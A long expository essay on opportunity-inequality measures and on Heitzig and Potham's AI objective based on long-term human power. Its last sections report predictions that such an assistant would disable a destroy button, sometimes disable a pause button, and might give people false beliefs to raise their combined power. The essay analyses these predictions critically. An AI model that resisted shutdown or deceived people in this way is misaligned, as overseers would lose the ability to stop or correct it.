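Knowing how much Ana and Ben can each do doesn't settle how an assistant should weigh one against the other. In the 1990s, several economists looked for an answer in the theory of income inequality, which already had an agreed way to say that one distribution is more equal than another. They hoped to do the same for opportunity profiles. Ok and Kranich (1995), in *The Measurement of Opportunity Inequality*, start from Sen's point that people with equal incomes may have unequal opportunities.

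### The model: transfers of income

The theory for incomes rests on the transfer principle (also called the Pigou-Dalton principle). If money moves from a richer person to a poorer one without reversing their order, the distribution becomes more equal. For example, if three people earn 10, 20 and 60, moving 5 from the richest to the poorest gives 15, 20 and 55.

The Lorenz ordering compares distributions with the same total. It lists incomes from lowest to highest and keeps a running total. One distribution ranks above another if none of its running totals is lower and at least one is higher.

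| Incomes | Running totals |
|---|---|
| 10, 20, 60 | 10, 30, 90 |
| 15, 20, 55 | 15, 35, 90 |
| 10, 40, 40 | 10, 50, 90 |
| 20, 20, 50 | 20, 40, 90 |

The second row ranks above the first, as the transfer principle requires. The last two rows are unranked relative to each other, because the poorest person does better in one and the two poorest together do better in the other.

A theorem that Hardy, Littlewood and Pólya published in 1934 connects the Lorenz ordering to equalising transfers and welfare functions. One distribution ranks at least as high as another in the Lorenz ordering exactly when a series of equalising transfers leads from the second to the first, ignoring who holds which income. This is also exactly when every inequality-averse welfare function ranks the first at least as high as the second. One such function adds up people's utilities, assuming that each extra pound is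 worth less to someone who already has more. People who disagree about how much equality matters can therefore still agree on every comparison that the Lorenz ordering makes.

### Giving an option that the giver keeps

People can often share an option without losing it, whereas someone who gives money away no longer has it. If Ben tells Ana about a hire firm with plenty of cars, both of them can use it. Ok and Kranich build their version of the transfer principle on this feature of options.

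They consider two people, or two classes of people such as women and men, and assume a common ranking of menus in which a menu ranks at least as high as any menu it contains. An equalising transfer gives the person with the lower-ranked menu one option that only the other person has. The other person keeps that option, and the recipient must not end up with the higher-ranked menu. If two different menus tie, the transfer gives each person an option that only the other had.

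Suppose Ana's hire firm has closed, so she has {train} while Ben has {red car, blue car}. Everyone prefers the train to either car and likes red at least as much as blue. This is Ok and Kranich's example ({a}, {b, c}), in which a is better than b and c. If menus rank by the number of options, two transfers lead to full equality:

| Step | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Start | train | red car, blue car |
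| Ana gains the red car | train, red car | red car, blue car |
| Ana gains the blue car and Ben gains the train | all three | all three |

Now suppose that we rank menus by their number of options and break ties by the best option. Ben starts ahead because he has two options and Ana has one. Giving Ana either car would tie them on number, but she would then overtake him because her train is the best option. No equalising transfer exists, and no series of transfers can lead to the profile in which both have everything. Ok and Kranich call this "a very troubling observation", since a preference for the train seems a poor reason for equalisation to be impossible.

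By counting options, Ok and Kranich recover the whole income theorem for two people. In their Lorenz ordering, one profile ranks above another if both contain the same options overall and, moving from the lower profile to the higher, nobody loses an option and somebody gains one. If one person still has more options than the other after the change, only the person with fewer may have gained. They prove that this ordering makes exactly the comparisons that follow from equalising transfers, and that these are also exactly the comparisons on which all welfare functions agree, provided the functions are inequality-averse in the corresponding sense.

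However, Ok and Kranich's ordering differs from the income ordering applied to counts. Suppose Ana has {train} and Ben has {train, red car, blue car}. In the usual profile, Ana has {train, red car} and Ben has {red car, blue car}. Moving from the first profile to the usual one changes the counts from 1 and 3 to 2 and 2. For incomes, this would be a clear gain in equality, but the ordering leaves the two profiles unranked because Ben loses the train, and Ok and Kranich's transfers never take an option away. For the same reason, the ordering cannot compare the profiles before and after an assistant moves Ben's blue car to Ana's hire firm.

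Ok and Kranich extend the ordering with two further axioms. Under the first, no profile is more equal than one in which both people have the same menu. Under the second, a profile becomes less equal when the person with more options gains another. The extended ordering can rank the profile with counts of 2 and 2 as more equal than the one with counts of 1 and 3. Taking the train from Ben makes the profile more equal, because he has more options than Ana, and then letting Ana use his red car makes it more equal still.

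But the first of those steps harms Ben without helping anyone. The extended ordering even ranks a profile in which both people have only the train above one in which Ana has {train, red car} and Ben has all three options. That ranking is reasonable if we consider equality alone, which is what Ok and Kranich set out to measure. But an assistant that pursued only equality could do well by taking options away.

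### Ok's theorem

Ok (1997), in *On opportunity inequality measurement*, tried several ways of defining an equalising transfer and found it "essentially impossible" to extend the transfer principle to opportunity profiles unless one ranks menus by the number of options they contain. Alcalde-Unzu and Ballester (2011), in *Ranking Opportunity Profiles through Dependent Evaluation of Policies*, describe the result as a uniqueness theorem, in which counting is the only complete ranking of menus compatible with both the reformulated transfer principle and some other basic properties of equality.

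A short argument, simpler than Ok's theorem and not taken from his paper, shows how the pressure towards counting arises. It uses Ok and Kranich's transfers and four conditions on the common ranking of menus:

- The ranking is complete.
- It is transitive.
- Adding an option always raises a menu's rank.
- Whenever one person's menu ranks above another's, some equalising transfer between them is possible.

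Take two menus of the same size that differ in only one option, such as {train, bicycle} and {car, bicycle}. Suppose the menu with the train ranks higher. The train is the only option its owner could transfer, but the recipient would then have {train, car, bicycle}, which is the higher-ranked menu plus a car. She would overtake, so no equalising transfer is possible, which contradicts the fourth condition. The same reasoning applies if the menu with the car ranks higher. Since the ranking is complete, the two menus must tie.

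One can turn any menu into any other of the same size by replacing one option at a time. Each new menu ties with the one before it, so by transitivity all menus of the same size tie. Adding an option always raises a menu's rank, so only the cardinality ranking remains.

The argument derives the tie between single-option menus, which Pattanaik and Xu had to assume in their theorem, from the requirement that it always be possible to narrow a gap. If {train} ranked above {car}, the person with only a car could catch up only by gaining the train, and would then have two options to the other's one.

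Money avoids the problem because people can divide it. If Ana has £10 more than Ben, she can give him £4, or a penny. A train service is all or nothing, and its value depends on what else is on the recipient's menu. Suppose the train has a weight of 3, each car has a weight of 1, and we rank menus by total weight. Ana's {train} scores 3 and Ben's {red car, blue car} scores 2. The gap is 1, but the only option Ana can transfer is worth 3, which would raise Ben's score to 5. Under counting, every gap is a whole number and every option is worth 1, so a single transferred option is never worth more than the gap.

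This argument for counting is weaker than it may seem, because it shows that counting makes the mathematics of transfers work, not that a person with a train and a person with a car are equally well off. Ok and Kranich themselves say that they chose counting for its simplicity, and that its main shortcoming is that it ignores preferences.

### Which condition to give up

Someone who wants to keep preferences or similarity in the ranking of menus has to drop something else. One possibility is to accept that gaps cannot always be narrowed. The transfer principle would then apply only where an equalising transfer exists, and there would be none between Ana with her train and Ben with his two cars. A planner could still open all three options to both of them at once, but the transfer principle would give no reason to do so.

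One could also deny that every extra option raises a menu's rank. If menus are ranked only by their best option, a transfer is always possible, because the person who is behind can gain the other's best option and become equal without moving ahead. But someone with only a train would then count as equal to someone with a train and two cars.

A third solution is to let the ranking be incomplete. If Ben ranks above Ana by set inclusion, he already has all her options, so she can gain any one of his without overtaking him. Savaglio and Vannucci (2007), in *Filtral preorders and opportunity inequality*, reproduce some of the main results about income inequality with such rankings, which combine set inclusion with a minimum threshold of opportunity. This keeps the transfer principle without treating a train and a car as equally valuable. However, set inclusion alone gives no guidance when Ana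 has {train} and Ben has {red car, blue car}, because neither counts as better off.

People can also transfer something else. In 2009, Kranich published an article on measuring opportunity inequality with monetary transfers, and Heitzig and Potham state a transfer principle for power measured in bits. Money and power measured this way are both divisible, so in principle a transfer can stop before the recipient overtakes the giver.

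Andreoli, Faure and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating allocations of opportunities*, replace sets of options with chances of reaching outcomes, such as levels of education. They imagine an observer who doesn't know which social group she will belong to. She gives each outcome a utility, works out the expected utility for each group, and averages a function Φ of these figures over the n groups:

V = (1/n) × [Φ(expected utility of group 1) + … + Φ(expected utility of group n)]

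If Φ rises more slowly at higher levels, a gain for a badly placed group counts more than the same gain for a well-placed one. Andreoli and colleagues look for comparisons that hold for every such Φ and every set of utilities consistent with an agreed, possibly incomplete, ranking of outcomes. When the outcomes are fully ordered and everyone would agree which groups are worse placed, their test resembles the Lorenz ordering. It compares the chances of the worst-placed group, then the average for the two worst-placed groups, and so on.

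They applied it to education in India, where adults from low castes have worse prospects than others. In their data from 2012, low-caste adults aged 30 to 40 did better in West Bengal than in neighbouring Odisha, while high-caste adults did better in Odisha. The two states had similar averages across both groups, but caste inequality was larger in Odisha. Kerala, which has a good reputation for education, had better average chances than Andhra Pradesh but did not rank above it, because opportunities in Kerala differed too much between castes.

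When there are only two outcomes, one good and one bad, one complete ranking that agrees with this test is based on the product of the groups' chances of the good outcome. Andreoli and colleagues credit this ranking to Mariotti and Veneziani. If two groups have chances of 0.9 and 0.3, the product is 0.27. Equalising the chances at 0.6 raises the product to 0.36.

Chances are easy to divide, and data on outcomes are much easier to find than lists of options. But this approach loses part of what made opportunity sets interesting. For example, it can't distinguish the two versions of Jill's life, because she is certain to become an engineer in both. A group's low chances may also reflect what its members want, not just what is open to them. Andreoli and colleagues deliberately take no position on how far people are responsible for their outcomes.

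### Weighting people by rank

A different response is to accept some notion of who is better off and ask which rankings of whole profiles are reasonable. Alcalde-Unzu and Ballester, in *On ranking opportunity distributions*, showed that many apparently different proposals belong to one of two families. Their 2011 paper sets these families out for three people, using four axioms:

- **Anonymity:** exchanging people's whole menus makes no difference.
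- **Assimilation:** giving everyone the same new option is never worse than giving nobody anything, or than giving people different new options.
- **Priority for the poor:** when the menus are nested, each containing the next, giving an option to someone with a smaller menu is never worse than giving it to someone with a larger one. It is strictly better than doing nothing if the person with the smallest menu gains an option that the other two already have.
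- **Independence:** making the same changes to two profiles with nested menus doesn't alter which is better, provided that nobody changes places.

The meaning of changing places, and therefore which family results, depends on whether one person counts as better off than another whenever they have more options, or only when their menu contains the other's.

If advantage depends on number, the axioms lead to a weighted sum of the three people's counts:

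score = (fewest options) + m × (middle number) + r × (most options)

The weight r cannot exceed m, and m cannot exceed 1, so people with fewer options never count for less. Weights may be negative, but all three must add up to at least zero, since otherwise giving everyone a new option would make things worse. A profile with a higher score always ranks higher, but the axioms don't determine how to rank profiles with equal scores.

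With m and r both equal to 1, the score is the total number of options people hold. With both equal to 0, it is the number held by whoever has fewest, so maximising it makes the worst-off person as well off as possible, which is the maximin rule. With m = 0 and r = −1, the score is the smallest count minus the largest. This rule belongs to a class that Kranich's *Equitable Opportunities* (1996) derives from axioms. For two people, one profile is more equitable than another under Kranich's rule if the difference between the two counts is smaller.

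John Weymark's 2003 generalised Gini indices of equality of opportunity also weight people by their rank. They are named after the Gini coefficient for incomes, which is based on the gaps between every pair of people. With three people, the gaps on either side of the middle person add up to the gap between the lowest and the highest. All three gaps therefore sum to twice the largest one, and the middle person's count doesn't affect the total. This is why a simple Gini comparison of three counts gives the same ranking as Kranich's weights of 1, 0 and −1. Generalised Gini indices allow other weights that favour people lower down.

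Ok and Kranich point out a weakness in Kranich's rule for the two-person case. If Ana has {train, red car} and Ben has {red car, blue car}, the rule treats their profile as perfectly equal because each has two options. It ranks this profile the same as one in which both have all three options, since the difference in counts is zero in each. Ok and Kranich's ordering ranks the profile with all three options higher, because each person has gained an option that only the other had.

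### Weighting options by how many people share them

If advantage depends on set inclusion instead, the axioms lead to a sum over options:

score = (options that all three have) + b × (options that at least two have) + c × (options that at least one has)

The same limits apply to these weights, so c cannot exceed b, b cannot exceed 1, and all three must add up to at least zero. An option that all three people share appears in every term, while an option available to only one person appears only in the last.

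When b and c are both 0, only the options that everyone has matter. *Ranking opportunity profiles on the basis of the common opportunities* (Herrero, Iturbe-Ormaetxe and Nieto, 1998) studies rules of this type. An earlier working paper (Iturbe Ormaetxe, Herrero and Nieto, 1995) describes several versions, all of which rank profiles by the size of the common menu and use other criteria only to break ties.

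When the three menus are nested, the two families give the same scores for the same weights. The smallest menu contains the options that everyone has, the middle menu contains those that at least two people have, and the largest contains every option. The families can give different scores only when two people each have an option the other lacks.

If Cara joins Ana and Ben, we can compare two profiles. In the rotating profile, each person lacks a different option. In the nested profile, everyone has the train, two people also have the red car, and only Cara has the blue one.

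| | Rotating profile | Nested profile |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | train, red car | train |
| Ben | red car, blue car | train, red car |
| Cara | blue car, train | train, red car, blue car |
| Counts, lowest to highest | 2, 2, 2 | 1, 2, 3 |
| Options that all three have | 0 | 1 |
| Options that at least two have | 3 | 2 |
| Options that at least one has | 3 | 3 |
| Score by total | 6 | 6 |
| Score by maximin | 2 | 1 |
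| Score by Kranich's rule | 0 | −2 |
| Score by common options | 0 | 1 |

The disagreement doesn't depend on the particular weights. In the family that weights people, the rotating profile leads by 1 − r, so it ranks higher unless the best-off person counts as much as everyone else. In the family that weights options, the nested profile leads by 1 − b, so it ranks higher unless an option that two people share counts as much as one that all three share.

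Arlegi Pérez and Nieto Vázquez studied when one can compare profiles using only the number of common options, the difference between people's option counts, or both. The two measures conflict here because the nested profile has more common options but also a larger difference in counts.

The preference for the nested profile is odd, given that it is derived from set inclusion. By set inclusion, Ana is worse off than both Ben and Cara in the nested profile, while nobody is worse off than anybody else in the rotating profile. Alcalde-Unzu and Ballester defend the assimilation axiom as a form of caution. Set inclusion does not measure the quality of options, so giving people different options might favour someone whose option turns out to be better, a risk avoided by giving everyone the same option.

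But caution seems to favour the rotating profile here. Suppose only one of the three options turns out to be good, and each is equally likely to be the one. In the rotating profile, each person has it with probability 2/3. In the nested profile, the probabilities are 1/3 for Ana, 2/3 for Ben and 1 for Cara. The average is the same, but the chances are much less equal. Mariotti and Veneziani's product is about 0.30 for the rotating profile and 0.22 for the nested one. A reason other than caution could favour the nested profile. It gives a one-in-three chance that everyone has the good option, which never happens in the rotating profile, and that could matter if the three want to travel together.

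A rule based only on common options also becomes less informative as more people join. One person who lives far from any station or hire firm can leave the common menu empty, and changes to the others' menus then matter only through the tie-breaking criteria. Maximin is also sensitive to the worst-placed person, but it at least registers a gain when she acquires an option that nobody else has.

Both families end up counting options, even the one that starts from set inclusion, so their results depend on what is listed as one option. If a designer lists twenty train departures instead of one train, the counts in the rotating profile become 21 for Ana, 2 for Ben and 21 for Cara. In the nested profile, they become 20, 21 and 22. Maximin and Kranich's rule now both favour the nested profile, although nobody's travel has changed.

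### When the starting point matters

Independence implies that a change is judged the same way whatever options people had before, a consequence that Alcalde-Unzu and Ballester came to question. Suppose a policy gives one new option to each of the two people with the fewest options and two to the person with the most. In the family that weights people, this always changes the score by 1 + m + 2r. Maximin always ranks the result as better, because the person with the fewest options gains one, while Kranich's rule always ranks it as worse, because the largest gap grows by one. Neither ranking depends on whether the three people started out equal.

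Their 2011 paper therefore replaces independence with two other axioms. Under policy monotonicity, a policy that does not reduce equality in one society does not reduce it in a less equal society either. The rationale is that a less equal society has more room for improvement. Intermediateness concerns two profiles with nested menus and no options in common. If one is more equal than the other, combining them produces a profile that ranks between the two.

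Maximin violates intermediateness, which requires the combination of two profiles to rank between them. Adding counts of 2, 2, 2 to counts of 1, 2, 3 gives 3, 4, 5. The smallest count is then 3, so maximin ranks the combination above both original profiles. To rank it between them, a rule has to use proportions. The smallest menu has a third of the total in the first profile, a sixth in the second and a quarter in the combination.

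If advantage depends on number, Alcalde-Unzu and Ballester's new axioms lead to this score, in which d is between 0 and 1:

score = (share of the person with fewest options) + d × (share of the middle person)

Here a person's share is her number of options divided by the sum of the three people's counts. If advantage depends on set inclusion, the score adds the number of options that all three have to d times the number that at least two have, then divides the total by the same sum.

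The policy that adds one, one and two options now has different effects in different places:

| Counts before | Counts after | Share of the person with fewest |
|---|---|---|
| 2, 2, 2 | 3, 3, 4 | Falls from 33% to 30% |
| 1, 2, 6 | 2, 3, 8 | Rises from 11% to 15% |

It makes an equal society less equal but a very unequal one more equal, because in the unequal society the person with the most options gains proportionally less than the others. The middle person's share moves in the same direction in both cases, so this holds for any permitted d.

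Using shares also solves a problem that Ok and Kranich left open. The Lorenz ordering for incomes needs equal totals, and economists usually extend it to unequal totals by assuming that inequality stays the same when all incomes grow in proportion. Ok and Kranich did not think they could formulate such an axiom for sets of options. In Alcalde-Unzu and Ballester's system it follows from the other axioms, at least for counts, so counts of 1, 2 and 3 are exactly as equal as counts of 2, 4 and 6.

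The new rules still rank the two profiles for Ana, Ben and Cara differently. The total is 6 in both profiles, so dividing by it doesn't change the rankings. The rotating profile ranks higher by number and the nested profile ranks higher by sharing, except in the second case when d is 1.

They also make it easier to improve a profile by removing options. If the counts fall from 1, 2, 3 to 1, 1, 1, the smallest share doubles from a sixth to a third, although two people have lost options and nobody has gained any. Maximin would rank the two profiles equally, and the total would fall by three. Alcalde-Unzu and Ballester present their rules as measures of equality, so a designer who used one as an assistant's whole objective would be using it for a different purpose.

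## An AI objective that sums people's power with priority to the weakest

Heitzig and Potham's objective falls whenever someone loses power and nobody gains any, which a pure measure of equality need not do. It still gives priority to the weakest, since a gain counts for more the less power a person has. In *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025), they chose an earlier version of the formulas largely for the incentives it would give an AI system. The 2026 paper tries to derive the formulas from axioms.

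The objective starts with a person's chance of attaining each possible goal. It combines these chances into a measure of that person's power, then combines power across people, over time and over uncertain futures. Like other goal-agnostic methods, it doesn't require an estimate of which goal the person has.

### The chance of attaining a goal

A goal is a set of states in which the person would have what she wants, such as all the states in which Ana is in town by noon. Her capability C for a goal equals 1 in any state that attains it. If the world model ends without attaining it, C is 0. In all other states,

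C(now) = γ × expected value of C(next step)

As before, γ discounts delay. The expectation assumes that Ana acts as she would if she had this goal, that other people act as they would on average across their own possible goals, and that the assistant follows its own policy. If Ana would reach town in two steps with probability 0.9, and γ is 0.99, her capability is 0.99² × 0.9, or about 0.88.

Heitzig and Potham's axioms don't quite determine this formula. They require capability to depend only on the probabilities of what happens, to be 0 exactly when the goal is out of reach, and to stay below 1 until the person attains it. Current capability must also depend on the possible capabilities at the next step, in a way that satisfies an independence condition like the one in expected utility theory. The axioms allow many formulas that transform capability before and after taking the expectation.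 Heitzig and Potham use the simplest, a discounted expectation, and call this a "pragmatic choice". They thought the stricter axioms needed to single it out would be hard to defend outside a theory of rational choice.

### One person's power in bits

Goal-attainment power combines a person's capabilities for all her possible goals:

I = log₂ (C₁^ζ + C₂^ζ + …)

If a measure of power is neutral between goals, satisfies an independence axiom and always increases with capability, then a person's power depends on a sum with one term for each goal. Goals the person cannot reach must add nothing to the sum.

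The exponent ζ comes from a transfer principle that reverses the usual one. Suppose Ana has a capability of 0.6 for one goal and 0.4 for another. Raising the 0.6 to 0.7 and lowering the 0.4 to 0.3 must increase her power, because she can then rely more on one of them. With ζ = 2, the sum of the squared capabilities rises from 0.52 to 0.58. Any function that grows at an increasing rate would satisfy this axiom. Heitzig and Potham also require that discounting all capabilities by the same factor never change which of two situations gives a person more power, which leaves only C^ζ with ζ > 1. Finally, power in two unrelated parts of life must add up, which requires the logarithm.

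The axioms allow any ζ above 1. Heitzig and Potham prefer 2, partly for symmetry. If chance picks one of k outcomes whatever a person does, her power is (1 − ζ) × log₂ k bits. With ζ = 2, this is the negative of the log₂ k bits she has when she can pick the outcome herself.

If she can bring about either of two outcomes with certainty, the sum is 1² + 1² = 2, so her power is 1 bit. If she can only choose between two coin tosses over the same two outcomes, the sum is (1/2)² + (1/2)² = 1/2, and her power is −1 bit. If the two tosses have four different outcomes between them, the sum is 4 × (1/2)² = 1, and her power is 0 bits.

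These figures leave out one of Heitzig and Potham's axioms, coverage, which requires every state to meet at least one possible goal. Coverage keeps power from falling below zero, because the person always has a capability of 1 for at least one goal. The table uses the earlier example of Ben, who can ask for a red or a blue car on the hire firm's website. It assumes negligible discounting and ζ = 2, and the last column adds one goal that Ben has already attained.

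| What the firm does | Empowerment | Power without coverage | Power with coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always sends the right colour | 1 | 1 | 1.58 |
| Sends the wrong colour one time in ten | 0.53 | 0.70 | 1.39 |
| Tosses a coin | 0 | −1 | 0.58 |
| Always sends the wrong colour, and Ben knows | 1 | 1 | 1.58 |
| Always sends the wrong colour, and Ben doesn't know | 1 | Minus infinity | 0 |

The last two rows show the main advantage over empowerment, since empowerment is the same whether or not Ben knows how to get what he wants. Similarly, the control panel with a thousand unexplained buttons gives about 10 bits of empowerment but about −10 bits of goal-attainment power without coverage. *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment*, a post on the forum LessWrong, warns that formal notions of empowerment may be unsuitable for an AI agent to optimise, and mentions an AI that hands a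 person a remote control to the universe. Heitzig and Potham's measure partly addresses this worry, because a remote control that the person cannot work would add little to their power.

The measure's preference for reliability can outweigh the value of choice, so it can rank one dependable train slightly above a choice between two less dependable ones. Someone with one certain goal has 0 bits, while someone who can choose between two goals, each attainable 70% of the time, has log₂ 0.98, or −0.03 bits.

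Heitzig and Potham also prove that goal-attainment power is never less than empowerment under certain conditions. There must be one person making one decision, with each final outcome as a separate goal and no other goals, so coverage does not hold. The person must always take the best action for her goal, and ζ must be 1. For larger ζ, power is never less than

max [I(A; S′) − (ζ − 1) × H(S′ | A)]

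This is empowerment with a penalty for results that remain uncertain once we know the action. In the coin-toss case with ζ = 2, both sides of the inequality equal −1, so power can fall below ordinary empowerment, which is 0 here. The inequality may fail if the person makes mistakes. Heitzig and Potham only conjecture that something similar holds for a series of decisions.

### Combining people's power

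The axioms for combining people resemble those for the distributions of options in the previous section, but they apply to numbers instead of sets. Anonymity now applies to levels of power, so the assistant may not favour its user. Independence says that if a person's power is the same in two situations, her level does not affect which of them is better. If more power for anyone is always an improvement, and small changes in power never cause jumps, situations must rank by a sum

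f(I₁) + f(I₂) + …

with the same increasing function f for everyone.

Another axiom concerns delay. Halving everyone's capabilities takes 2 bits from each person when ζ = 2, and Heitzig and Potham require that such a change leave the ranking of situations as it was. The terms on which a small loss to Ana is worth a small gain to Ben can then depend only on how far apart the two are, not on how much power they have. Apart from changes of scale, only three kinds of function have this property:

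| f(I) | Effect |
|---|---|
| I | Adds up everyone's bits |
| 2^(ξI) | Gives priority to the strongest |
| −2^(−ξI) | Gives priority to the weakest |

Here ξ is a positive number. The transfer principle applies to bits of power instead of money, so an extra bit must be worth less to people who already have more. Only the negative exponential in the last row meets that condition.

Limited trade-off leads to the same function. Under this condition, one person can suffer a loss that no gain to an equally powerful person would outweigh. That rules out the other two functions, which grow without limit and so let a large enough gain outweigh any loss, whereas −2^(−ξI) never rises above zero.

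Heitzig and Potham present these two axioms as alternative ways to reach the negative exponential. But another of their axioms, disempowerment focus, also rules out the other functions. It requires that adding a person with unlimited power to the population change nothing, whereas under either of the other functions her term would outweigh everybody else's. Someone who prefers to add up bits must therefore reject this axiom too.

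Requiring one person's power in unrelated parts of life to add up again brings in a logarithm, and the result is

P = −log₂ (2^(−ξI₁) + 2^(−ξI₂) + …)

If people can attain their goals with certainty and ξ = 1, each term in the sum is 1 divided by the number of goals the person can attain. This makes the profiles from earlier sections easy to compare.

| Profile | Attainable goals | Sum | P |
|---|---|---|---|
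| Blue car stays at Ben's hire firm | 2, 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Blue car moves to Ana's | 3, 1 | 1.33 | −0.42 |
| Rotating profile for three people | 2, 2, 2 | 1.5 | −0.58 |
| Nested profile for three people | 1, 2, 3 | 1.83 | −0.87 |

The assistant would leave the blue car where it is, and it would prefer the rotating profile to the nested one. The rule approaches maximin as ξ grows and a simple sum of bits as ξ shrinks towards zero. With ξ = 1, a small gain to someone with 1 bit counts eight times as much as the same gain to someone with 4 bits.

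P also falls whenever the population grows, because each person adds a positive term to the sum. Two people with 1 bit each have a P of 0, but three such people have a P of −0.58. This doesn't matter in the model, where the population is fixed. If people could drop out of the sum, for example by dying, their removal would raise P. Heitzig and Potham expect problems of population ethics to arise in very large settings, as they do in theories of welfare.

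### Why this does not contradict Ok's theorem

Ok found that a transfer principle for opportunity sets leads to measuring them by counting options. Heitzig and Potham also use a transfer principle, but their measure responds to reliability, delay and skill as well. They do not discuss Ok's theorem, so the following explanation is an inference from the two sets of axioms.

In Ok's setting, a transfer moves a whole, specific option from one person to another, which can put the recipient ahead of the person who started ahead. Heitzig and Potham express each person's situation as a number of bits before stating their principle, so a transfer can be any fraction of a bit.

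Suppose Ana has one certain goal, which gives her 0 bits, while Ben can attain either of two goals 80% of the time, which gives him log₂ (2 × 0.8²), or 0.36 bits. If Ana gained one of Ben's goals at the same reliability, she would have 0.71 bits and overtake him. A transfer of 0.18 bits would make them equal. This could happen if a new service let Ana attain a second goal 36% of the time, while the reliability of Ben's two goals fell from 80% to 75%. Under the axiom, the equal situation would be better even if no such change were possible.

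When every goal on the list is either certain or impossible, the measure still ranks people by counting the goals they can attain. Neutrality between goals leads to counting here, as indifference between single-option sets does in Pattanaik and Xu's theorem.

### What a bit assumes about two people

Economists often doubt that two people's utilities can be compared, because utility has no natural unit. Heitzig and Potham point out that capability always lies between 0 and 1, so nobody can dominate the total with enormous utilities. However, a common range does not show that attaining a goal matters as much to Ana as to Ben. The axiom of anonymity assumes that one bit counts the same for both. The comparison also assumes that the assistant has not divided one person's goals more finely than the other's.

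The formula also allows a different discount factor for each person. Suppose Ana and Ben can each attain either of two goals with certainty after ten steps. If γ is 0.99 for Ana and 0.9 for Ben, she has 0.71 bits and he has −2.04, again without coverage. With ξ = 1, a small gain to Ben then counts nearly seven times as much as the same gain to Ana, although they have the same options. This is defensible because distant goals are less useful to someone who will have lost interest by the time he attains them. But if an assistant underestimates Ben's patience, it could neglect Ana as a result.

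Estimates of skill have similar effects. The measure assigns a person less power if she cannot make good use of her options, as capability theorists recommend when they discuss conversion factors. But if an assistant knew little about Ben and overestimated how well he copes with the hire firm's website, it would give his needs too little weight.

### Power over time and under uncertainty

The next step combines power at different times, with P₀ for the present, P₁ for the next step, and so on:

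T = −log₂ (2^(−ηP₀) + γᵣ × 2^(−ηP₁) + γᵣ² × 2^(−ηP₂) + …)

The factor γᵣ is the assistant's own discount factor, and η determines how strongly it penalizes uneven power over time. Most of the axioms are standard in the theory of saving, such as a preference for having power sooner. They allow a discounted sum of bits or either kind of exponential. Heitzig and Potham include no transfer principle for time and simply choose the version that favours steady power. With η = 1 and negligible discounting, this version ranks two periods with 1 bit each above a period with 0 bits followed by one with 2 bits.

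Uncertainty about the future leads to the same three possibilities. Heitzig and Potham again choose the cautious one, because they want the assistant to reduce uncertainty:

L = −log₂ (expected value of 2^(−ρT))

With ρ = 1, an even chance of 0 or 2 bits is worth 0.68 bits, less than 1 bit for certain. This value of ρ also lets the assistant compute L step by step from the possible next states. Aggregating across people before aggregating over time is another choice that Heitzig and Potham make mainly for practical reasons.

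The assistant picks actions at random instead of always taking the one with the highest L. The probability of each action is proportional to 2^(βᵣQ), where Q is the long-term power the assistant expects after the action. If βᵣ is 5, an action that leads to one more bit of power is 32 times as likely. Heitzig and Potham want this randomness because the measure will almost certainly miss some aspects of power, and strict maximisation could sacrifice them.

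The axioms therefore leave seven numbers for a designer to set. Heitzig and Potham used these in a simulation in 2025:

| Parameter | Effect of a higher value | Value |
|---|---|---|
| γₕ | Distant goals count for more | 0.99 |
| ζ | Reliability counts for more | 2 |
| ξ | More priority to the weakest | 1 |
| η | More preference for steady power | 1.1 |
| γᵣ | Later power counts for more | 0.99 |
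| ρ | More caution about uncertainty | 1, implied by the 2025 formulas |
| βᵣ | Closer to strict maximisation | 5 |

Heitzig and Potham also suggest that an assistant could pursue its user's goals in the ordinary way and use the measure only to rule out actions that it expects to reduce people's power in the long run.

### Predicted behaviour

Heitzig and Potham work out what an assistant with this objective would do in several small invented situations. They predict that it will tell people in advance how it will respond to them. In an example from their 2025 paper, the assistant can do task A or task B, and a person has two buttons. If the assistant commits to doing A when she presses one button and B when she presses the other, she has 1 bit of power if she is fully rational. If it leaves the buttons unlabelled, she has to guess, and her power is −1 bit. Doing A without asking leaves her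 with 0 bits, so by this measure it is better to give her no choice than a choice she cannot understand.

The assistant will also sometimes ask for confirmation. Suppose a person gives the wrong answer 10% of the time, her discount factor is 0.99, and a failed confirmation means starting again. One confirmation raises the discounted chance that she gets what she wanted from 0.89 to 0.96, and a second lowers it slightly. The 2025 paper recommended two confirmations because its formula did not discount the time taken by the first round.

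Other predictions are that the assistant will follow helpful social norms, such as driving on the side where people expect it, and limit the number of options it offers. Some predictions are less welcome, such as that it might give people false beliefs about one another if that raised their combined power. The assistant would also withhold dangerous options. The 2025 paper imagines a pill that would put a person into a permanent coma. If she can attain 100 other goals, the assistant gives her the pill only if the chance that she takes it is below about one in a million per step.

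### Pausing and destroying the assistant

In another example, the assistant can enable or disable a pause button and a destroy button. Its help raises a person's power from x bits to y bits. Each enabled button adds 1 bit because it gives her another decision, but pressing pause ends the help temporarily and pressing destroy ends it for good. Heitzig and Potham conclude that the assistant will usually disable the destroy button. They expect it to enable the pause button unless the person is too likely to press a button or the help adds too much power.

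An error in the appendix proof affects the numbers. The 2025 version measured power in this example by the number of attainable goals, so the penalty for a person with y goals was y^(−ξη). The 2026 version measures power in bits, so by its definitions the penalty should be 2^(−ξηy), but it keeps the old expression. In its numerical example, the help raises a person's power from 90 to 100 bits, and the assistant allows pausing if the chance of a pause is below about 1 in 11 per step.

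The corrected condition is easy to derive when ξη = 1. Enabling the pause button halves the penalty, because it adds 1 bit. But each step spent paused multiplies the penalty by 2^d, where d = y − x is the value of the help in bits. If p is the chance of a pause at each step, the pause button alone is better than no button only if

½ × [(1 − γᵣp) + γᵣp × 2^d] < 1

which simplifies to γᵣp < 1/(2^d − 1). The table assumes that γᵣ = 0.99.

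| Value of the help | Highest chance of a pause per step |
|---|---|
| 1 bit | No limit |
| 2 bits | 34% |
| 3 bits | 14% |
| 5 bits | 3.3% |
| 10 bits | 0.1% |

In the published example, the limit is therefore about 1 in 1,000 instead of 1 in 11. The correction also lowers the limit for the destroy button. If the help is worth 3 bits and pauses are very rare, the assistant enables that button only if the chance that the person uses it is below about 0.03% per step, compared with about 0.25% under the approximate formula in the appendix.

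The prediction that the assistant usually permits pausing thus holds when its help is worth only a few bits, or when people seldom pause it. An assistant would have a strong reason to disable the button if people depended on it heavily or if it overestimated its own usefulness, which are also the cases where people may most need to stop it.

### The assistant's own power

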